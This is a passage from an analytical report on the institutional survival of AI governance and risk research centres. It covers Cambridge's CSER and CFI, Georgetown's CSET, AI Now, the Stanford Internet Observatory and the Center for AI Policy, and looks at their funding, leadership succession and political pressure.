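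| CHIA | Umang Bhatt | Trustworthy AI | Transparent, fair and accountable AI |
| CHIA | Ariel Goldstein | Cognitive science and AI | Unconscious thought in humans |

The announcement doesn't specify whether any of the posts are permanent, and the job titles don't show it either. In December 2025 CSER advertised for another assistant professor in global risk and resilience, the title Hammer and Marcoci hold. This post was fixed-term, with funding for "3 years in the first instance", according to the University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025). The recruit would design and teach parts of the MPhil, supervise students and help with admissions.

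The Institute for Technology and Humanity's 2026 staff list, *Academic staff*, lists Caviola and Peters as "University Assistant Professors", while others, such as CSER's Shahar Avin, are "Assistant Research Professors". Caviola and Peters therefore appear to belong to the university's regular teaching staff, whose positions are usually more secure than research contracts. Christoph Winter, who works on law and AI at CFI, has the same kind of title as Caviola and Peters. These titles don't prove that any of the three has a permanent contract.

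The institute manager's job is permanent, while CSER's assistant professorship, which has the same salary range (£47,389 to £59,966), is fixed-term. Cambridge was evidently more confident that it would need an institute manager than that it could keep paying for another person to teach CSER's students.

Three years may be enough to change that. The new assistant professor could teach three cohorts of MPhil students before the money ran out, and steady enrolment would make it easier to argue for an extension. If few students came, the university could let the contract end.

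### Who leads CSER and CFI?

CSER took the same approach at a more senior level when it sought a permanent director to replace Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had been interim director. Support from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for a full five-year post, and Matthew Connelly, a historian at Columbia University, took it in July 2023. According to FLI's *University of Cambridge* (2023), which records a $1 million grant to CSER, the centre could not have recruited a director without this support.

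A donor had funded Connelly's post for five years, until 2028, but by November 2024 he was leaving to become vice dean for AI initiatives at Columbia.

Cambridge advertised for a new director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) on a one-year contract from January 2025, full-time or part-time, possibly on loan from another employer. The duties included leading CSER's efforts "to secure longevity for the Centre within the University". According to the advertisement, *Director (Fixed term)*, the year would give CSER time to make the case for a permanent post, "conditional on the success" of the new MPhil. This is the clearest evidence that teaching affects whether a Cambridge centre can keep its staff, because the university states the condition openly, whereas the link between fees and the six assistant professorships is mostly an inference.

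The advertisement doesn't explain why the new director couldn't have the remaining three and a half years of Connelly's post. FLI may have given the money for Connelly in particular, or CSER may have needed it for something else.

S. M. Amadae, a political scientist, became CSER's director in March 2025. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* describes her as tenured at the University of Helsinki. She was still director in May 2026, so the post has lasted more than a year, but there is no public confirmation that it has become permanent. A tenured job elsewhere makes a short contract easier to accept, but it also gives Amadae, like Connelly and GPI's Eva Vivalt, another university to return to.

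CFI has two leaders. The philosopher Stephen Cave is its academic director and also co-directs the Institute for Technology and Humanity with CHIA's Anna Korhonen. Rachel Adams, founder and chief executive of the Global Centre on AI Governance, became CFI's executive director to share the work, according to the institute's *Dr Rachel Adams*.

Adams's post may be temporary too. The University of Cambridge's *Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity* advertised a job with the same title, for three days a week, as one year's cover from 1 January 2026. If this is the post Adams took, it will end within weeks unless Cambridge extends it. That would be less dangerous for CFI than Connelly's departure was for CSER, because Cave is there and could take over again.

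### What did survival cost?

Teaching takes time away from research. CSER's MPhil includes at least 48 hours of seminars and 8 hours of practical classes, plus 10 hours of individual supervision for each student, according to the University of Cambridge. For a class of 20, that would come to at least 256 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, not counting time spent preparing seminars or reading applications. The 20 students could also submit up to 490,000 words of essays and dissertations for marking. At CFI, 65 MSt students with five dissertation supervisions each would need 325 meetings.

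Several people share this work, and some of it helps their research. CSER's optional modules change from year to year with its staff's interests, so a researcher studying AI treaties could teach a module on them. One of the four taught modules in CFI's MSt is about governing AI. The MSt's students have included senior people from technology companies, city councils and the National Health Service, some of whom may be able to use what they learn. These students pay to attend for two years, while a think tank would normally have to find such people and persuade them to come to a briefing.

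Student fees also make a centre less dependent on any one donor. If one student in a class of 65 dislikes a lecturer's findings, the centre loses very little. But students as a group influence what the centre teaches, because a course on a narrow subject may not fill. CSER's MPhil covers global risk in general, including policy for reducing it, and a course on AI policy alone might have attracted fewer people.

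The wide range of subjects at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) isn't due to the MPhil, though. A CSER report from about 2020 already listed biological risks, the environment and AI among the centre's main areas. Its new staff continue that mix. Hammer studies infectious disease, Marcoci studies AI, and Amadae, whose research includes nuclear war as well as AI, helped launch an open course on nuclear weapons in May 2026. CFI's founders likewise wanted a wider remit than CSER's work on catastrophic risks from AI.

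AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint CFI and CSER programme led by Ó hÉigeartaigh, does the work most like that of GovAI or AIGI. It studies the long-term effects of AI and the policies that could improve them. When Connelly became director, Ó hÉigeartaigh could concentrate more on AI governance and safety, so FLI's money for a director probably helped this programme too.

It's harder to tell whether the programme has kept its staff. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's undated web page *AI* names 14 people. One had left by 2021 and two are associate fellows, who may work mainly elsewhere. Of the other 11, six appear on the institute's 2026 staff list, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cave. The remaining five may not have left, because the list also omits Hammer, Marcoci and Goldstein, who had joined only recently.

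At least one of the five, Henry Shevlin, CFI's associate director for education, did take another job. He joined Google DeepMind in May 2026 to work on machine consciousness and preparations for artificial general intelligence, as Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reported. Course fees may help a centre keep a post, but the centre still can't match an AI company's salary.

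The programme still has a leader and several researchers, but it is unclear whether it produces less policy work than before. CSER counted 24 publications in 2022, before it had a master's course, but that figure covers all its subjects. A proper comparison would track the programme's own papers and government briefings since before the degrees began, and record how many hours each researcher now spends teaching. A donor who mainly wants AI policy research could ask Cambridge for the teaching figures and offer to pay for someone else to do some of that teaching.

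## What happened to US centres and think tanks when founders left or money ran out?

CSET has kept operating since its founder left and its founding money ran down, without the student fees that help support the Cambridge centres. But it has fewer staff than in 2023, and its donor lists don't show whether it can afford to stay at its present size. Among other American groups, AI Now left its university and carried on, the Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff, and the Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed.

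### CSET's first $100 million

Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. His reputation was a large part of why Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown $55 million over five years in January 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists his possible departure as a risk and states that the funder "would need to reconsider" its support if he left.

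Matheny, CSET's founder, left in early 2021 for a job in the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder, gave it another $8 million that January and recommended a further $38.92 million over three years in August. Together, these grants increased Open Philanthropy's total commitment to CSET by 85%.

CSET valued the August agreement at $42 million, about $3 million more than the funder did, and the reason for the gap isn't public. The three grants on the funder's website total $101.9 million, compared with the $97 million Politico reported. CSET expected the money to last through 2025, an average of about $14.6 million a year over seven years.

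The timing of the August grant also helped, because the founding grant still had more than two years to run and the new director, Dewey Murdick, didn't have to start by looking for money. Murdick told Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, that the first grant was "basically a risk" and that the new one validated CSET's work (*CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*).

### Two successors from the founding team

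Murdick had been CSET's founding director of data science. He started as interim director, according to CNAS's *Dr. Dewey Murdick*, and led the centre for nearly five years. Helen Toner succeeded him on 2 September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She had been CSET's first director of strategy and had previously worked at Open Philanthropy. Toner also started as interim director and still had that title in late April 2026, but by July CSET's *Our Team* listed her as executive director.

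Both times, Georgetown could choose someone who already knew the staff and the main funder. Georgetown also doesn't seem to require that a professor run CSET, since Toner's highest listed degree is a master's. Harvard's rule about faculty leaders would have prevented a similar succession there.

Matheny may still have been essential to starting CSET. Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, told Toner that CSET "only exists because of Jason Matheny", since funders trusted him on a subject they had barely considered (ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025)). But by August 2021, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and over 120 reports, so the funder could judge it on its work.

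A founder who leaves can also become a competitor. Matheny became RAND's chief executive in 2022, and RAND then received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Toner told ChinaTalk that RAND now had a huge programme on emerging technology and national security. She welcomed this as proof that CSET's approach worked, but said CSET also had to show what made it different. The two were now asking the same funder for money, though there is no evidence that RAND's grants would otherwise have gone to CSET.

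### What replaced the founding money?

Murdick wrote in CSET's annual report for 2023 that the centre would diversify its funding. CSET's 2025 annual report lists 13 donors for that year, and Open Philanthropy isn't one of them. The two largest, Google.org and the individual donor Craig Falls, each gave at least $1 million. Four others gave between $100,000 and $1 million: the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the NobleReach, Smith Richardson and Hewlett foundations.

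The bands are too wide to show whether this was enough. The 13 gifts came to at least $2.4 million. CSET's running list of donors puts both Falls and Google.org below $10 million in total, so the 2025 gifts can't have come to much more than $24 million. If each of about 50 staff costs $200,000 a year, including benefits and running costs, CSET would need $10 million a year, and the 2025 gifts would last anywhere from three months to more than two years.

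Open Philanthropy's absence from the 2025 list doesn't prove that it has stopped supporting CSET, because its earlier grants were meant to cover that year. In September 2026 CSET's running list still used the funder's old name, which weakly suggests that CSET had received no large grant under the new one. CSET may also have savings left from its founding years.

Some of the newer funding is smaller and shorter-term. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a 12-month grant of $275,000 to CSET in October 2024. Open Philanthropy had provided about that much every week on average. CSET also invites companies, foundations and individuals to support it by joining its membership programme, the CSET Forum.

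The change could affect what CSET studies. In 2021 Murdick said the centre's funding let researchers choose the most important topics "without being wedded to short-term project deliverables." The Hewlett grant preserves some of that freedom because it is general support for the centre, but a director with a dozen one-year grants has to spend much more time renewing them.

### Did CSET shrink?

CSET's staff has fallen by about a fifth since 2023. The table uses CSET's own counts where it has published them. The 2026 figure counts the people on its staff page, excluding non-resident fellows and affiliates.

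| Date | Director | Staff | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Murdick | More than 50 full-time | More than 120 reports since 2019 |
| 2023 | Murdick | 63 full-time | More than 100 analyses, plus at least 25 translations |
| 2024 | Murdick | No figure | More than 80 analyses, plus dozens of translations |
| 2025 | Murdick, then Toner | About 50 | No total |
| July 2026 | Toner | 49 | No total |

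The 2023 figures come from CSET (2023), and the 2024 figures from CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). Toner described a "50-person team" in an interview quoted in CSET's *Helen Toner Wants to Be the People's Voice*. She may have been rounding, and the staff page may include part-time employees, so the fall could be a little larger or smaller than it looks.

CSET's output seems to have fallen less than its staff numbers since 2024. Its *Reports* pages list roughly 70 items, including translations, for the year to April 2025 and about 90 for the next 17 months, a drop from nearly six a month to just over five. These counts give a short translation the same weight as a year-long study, so they don't measure changes in research quality.

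Most of the fall in CSET's staff came before the founding money was due to run out at the end of 2025. CSET may have cut spending early to make the money last, but some staff probably left for government or better-paid jobs, as others had since its first years. The funder therefore determined how large CSET became, and probably how much it shrank. Losing Matheny did little visible damage because he left capable successors and several years of money.

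### AI Now left New York University

The AI Now Institute studies the social effects of AI and argues for stronger regulation. It launched at New York University (NYU) on 15 November 2017, according to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*. Its founders, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, were on the faculty of NYU's engineering school. AI Now has since become independent, and neither founder runs it. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now lead it as co-executive directors. Whittaker became president of the messaging service Signal in 2022.

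Public profiles of AI Now differ on basic facts. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, lists its founding year as 2007, ten years too early, and still places it at NYU. The site also describes AI Now as a project sponsored by Aspiration, a technology nonprofit. If that is right, AI Now moved from one legal host to another, though a fiscal sponsor usually interferes much less than a university. AI Now may also have used a sponsor temporarily before becoming an independent charity, as GovAI did.

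There is no public sign that NYU or politics forced AI Now out. The Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation supported it and could fund its work wherever it was based, so its survival seems to have depended more on its funders and new directors than on NYU or its founders. But nobody has published an account of the move as detailed as those from former FHI staff, so any quarrels with the university may have stayed private.

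### Two accounts of the Stanford Internet Observatory

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO) in 2019 to study the abuse of online platforms. Republicans targeted it for its work on false claims about elections. Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, led a subcommittee that accused researchers, technology companies and government agencies of colluding to suppress conservative speech. The researchers denied this (Michigan Public, 2024).

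In June 2024, Platformer's *The Stanford Internet Observatory is being dismantled* reported that Stanford was winding the group down. Stamos had left as director the previous November. Stanford had not renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, the research director, and another contract had just expired. That left at most a handful of the team of eight, some of whom had been told to look for other jobs. Conservative groups had sued SIO and its researchers three times, costing Stanford millions of dollars in legal fees. Jordan's committee had also demanded documents involving students and published students' names.

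Stanford strongly disputed the report. In *Update on the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO)*, the observatory said that the university had not dismantled it "as a result of outside pressure", and that Stamos had stepped back for personal reasons. It acknowledged that its founding grants would soon run out. Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication, would take over, and the work on child safety would continue, along with a journal and an annual conference.

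Platformer and Stanford agree that Stamos had gone, that Hancock was taking over and that some of the work would continue. They disagree mainly about why the rest stopped. They also differ on elections. Platformer said SIO would do no more research on them, while Stanford said its researchers would still study the psychology of misinformation around the 2024 vote. These statements could both be accurate if SIO stopped tracking false claims as they spread but kept doing slower academic work.

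The pattern of what survived at SIO suggests that politics affected which work ended. A shortage of money alone might have reduced all of the work, but the most controversial project suffered most. There are also non-political reasons why some work may have survived. The journal had its own grant from the Omidyar Network, and child safety may have fitted Hancock's research better than elections did. Donors may also have avoided the election work because of the lawsuits, in which case political pressure helped cause the funding problem. Most likely, work ended when it did because the founding grants ran out, and politics determined which work was lost.

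Being hosted by Stanford both protected SIO and left it vulnerable. If SIO's eight staff cost $250,000 each, its budget was about $2 million a year, so Stanford probably spent at least a year of SIO's budget on defending it. Few independent groups of that size could have paid those bills without generous insurance. But Stanford also had to consider the interests of the rest of the university, and SIO, like FHI, had no board to defend it.

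The Washington Times reported that SIO's opponents welcomed the news. Less than two weeks later, the Supreme Court rejected a related case against federal officials because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had caused the harm they alleged. By then, SIO's two best-known leaders had left.

### The Center for AI Policy ran out of donors

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was an independent group in Washington that tried to persuade Congress to pass strong AI safety laws. It started in 2023 with a founding team of three and money from a small grants programme and private donors (Center for AI Policy). Its legislative director, Jason Green-Lowe, later replaced Thomas Larsen, its first chief executive.

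In 2025, Green-Lowe appealed publicly for money, writing that CAIP had failed to win support from traditional donors and would have to shut down within 30 days without new funding. It didn't raise enough. In CAIP's own newsletter, *AI Policy Weekly #77*, Kraus announced that CAIP was "essentially closed for the foreseeable future", but left open a small chance that new donations would revive it.

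Funders plainly decided the outcome, but they may have had good reasons for refusing. CAIP hired too quickly and put some people in jobs that didn't suit them. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founding members left early. But it could also show donors that it had held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years and persuaded three offices to change draft bills.

CAIP's focus on advocacy also made fundraising harder. Private foundations can't earmark grants for lobbying, and many donors worry that advocacy could make AI safety a partisan issue. CAIP probably couldn't have avoided the problem by joining a university, which would have been unlikely to accept a group whose main job was to campaign for legislation. Its failure is better evidence of how hard it is to fund advocacy than of how independent research groups fare in general.

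CAIP's case shows how quickly an independent group can close. FHI's contracts expired over several years, and Hancock's programme took over what was left of SIO. CAIP had no larger organisation to take on its staff, and its director warned of closure only a month ahead. Six months of savings would have given it time to approach more donors or move some projects elsewhere.

### Federal pressure since 2025

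The Trump administration has put far more pressure on universities than Jordan's committee did. In its campaign against Harvard, it tried to cancel contracts, freeze grants and stop the university from enrolling international students, according to a Wall Street Journal article that CSET summarised. Centres that rely on private money have less to lose directly. CSET has received less than $200,000 in total from the National Science Foundation.

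Research institutes that depend on government contracts are much more exposed when funding slows. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which the Department of Defense sponsors, works on cybersecurity and AI engineering. It cut 75 jobs in 2025 after new grants slowed, despite having taken in $148.8 million in grants and contracts in the 2024 fiscal year. Higher Ed Dive reported that the institute's managers said they had tried other savings first but could not absorb the costs.

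Think tanks with federal money had similar problems. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank that received much of its budget from Congress, cancelled events and cut staff after President Trump put it on a list of organisations to eliminate (E&E News' *Think tank reorients after Trump squeeze*). At the Institute for Defense Analyses, an independent nonprofit that works for the Pentagon, the government ended all the tasks it had commissioned for the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* reported that some staff could lose their jobs as a result. In these cases, dependence on federal money mattered more than university affiliation.

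Independence didn't protect think tanks from the earlier legal attacks either. The private lawsuit against Stamos and DiResta also named the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that had worked with SIO on election research. Since then, the administration's attacks on effective altruism have reached privately funded AI groups, whatever their legal form, through their donors.

University centres face some extra risks because the government can pressure the host for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2025 immigration officers detained Badar Khan Suri, an Indian researcher at another centre in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, which also houses CSET. A judge ordered his release in May. A 2025 tax law also raised the top tax rate on the investment income of the richest private universities from 1.4% to 8%. Together with the dispute over federal overhead rates, this could leave some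 hosts with less money to support centres that don't cover their own costs.

There is little public evidence so far that any of this has closed an AI governance centre or changed its findings. But a centre that drops a sensitive project before it starts leaves no public record, and what happened to SIO gives university administrators a reason to be cautious about research that angers the party in power.

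### How often do centres outlive their founding grants?

The best comparison is with the Engineering Research Centers that the National Science Foundation (NSF) has supported at American universities since 1985. The NSF funds each centre for about ten years, and its staff know from the start that the money will end. Surveys of centres whose NSF funding had ended found that roughly four in five were still operating.

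That is encouraging, but AI governance centres should probably expect a lower rate. NSF chooses its engineering centres in a national competition and expects them to recruit member companies, which often pay fees. The centres' directors are usually tenured professors whose laboratories can win other grants. The centres also have a decade to prepare, whereas CSET's founding grant covered five years and FHI began with enough money for three. Companies have less reason to pay for research on how governments should regulate them, and a policy centre might damage its credibility by accepting their money.

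"Still operating" is also a generous definition of survival, because it includes centres that have lost most of their budget and staff but kept their name. The Stanford Internet Observatory would have counted as surviving in the summer of 2024, even though a donor who had paid for its election research would have considered it a failure.

There is no equally reliable survival rate for think tanks. For years the main source on their numbers was an annual index from the University of Pennsylvania, which counted more than 2,000 in the United States in 2020. But a total can't show how many closed, because new think tanks replace old ones. The index also depended heavily on its founder, James McGann. He died in November 2021, and the edition published in January 2021 was the last.

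Any count of closures depends on how closure is defined. Some think tanks merge, and some keep a website for years after the last employee has left. CAIP stopped normal work while still hoping for a rescue, so a researcher might have recorded it as dormant or closed depending on the month.

### How much does losing a founder matter?

Research on founders has a similar problem identifying causes. A founder may leave because an organisation is failing, or because it is doing so well that someone else can run it. Comparing organisations that lost their founders with those that kept them therefore can't show the effect of the departure.

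Founders' deaths offer a better test than other departures because they are less likely to depend on how the organisation is doing. The economists Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied companies in Norway after the deaths of more than 500 entrepreneurs, and found large and lasting damage to the companies' performance. The effect wasn't limited to very young firms, and it was stronger when the founder was highly educated. That is worrying for research centres, where the founder is often the best-known scholar.

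But most founders of research groups don't die in the job, and they leave with some warning. Bridgespan's work on nonprofit successions suggests that keeping the founder in a clearly defined role can help the organisation, as long as the new leader has real authority. This challenges the usual advice that a founder should make a clean break. GovAI kept its founder in a similar way when Allan Dafoe stayed as president and Ben Garfinkel took over. Matheny left CSET completely, but two other members of the founding team were ready to lead.

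The AI cases fit the idea that preparation matters more than the departure itself. CSET and GovAI had experienced insiders who could take over. CSER hired an outside director who left after about 16 months, and GPI lost its second director before it closed. But these are only four cases, and a healthy organisation is more likely to have a good successor ready, so having one may be partly a sign of strength and not only a cause of it.

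### Why well-known survivors mislead

A list of respected research groups can't show a donor whether university centres or independent think tanks last longer, because it leaves out the groups that failed. Suppose donors start 50 university centres and 10 independent think tanks, and after ten years 10 of the centres and 5 of the think tanks are still open. A list of survivors would have twice as many university centres as think tanks, even though only 20% of the centres survived, compared with 50% of the think tanks.

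The ten institutions this report compares are also a selection of well-known names. Seven are still active, and the three that closed or largely wound down were all in universities. This isn't strong evidence that independence helps institutions survive, because the two independent think tanks in the group, GovAI and AI Now, both began inside universities. They count as independent only because they lasted long enough to leave. If either had collapsed in its second year, it would have counted as a failed university centre, so the comparison counts years spent under a university's protection in favour of independence.

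CAIP was independent from the beginning and closed after two years. Including it in the comparison makes independence look riskier, but one advocacy group is no better guide to the failure rate than two successful spin-outs. Dozens of smaller groups, both at universities and independent, have probably closed without a final report, press coverage or a notice on their websites.
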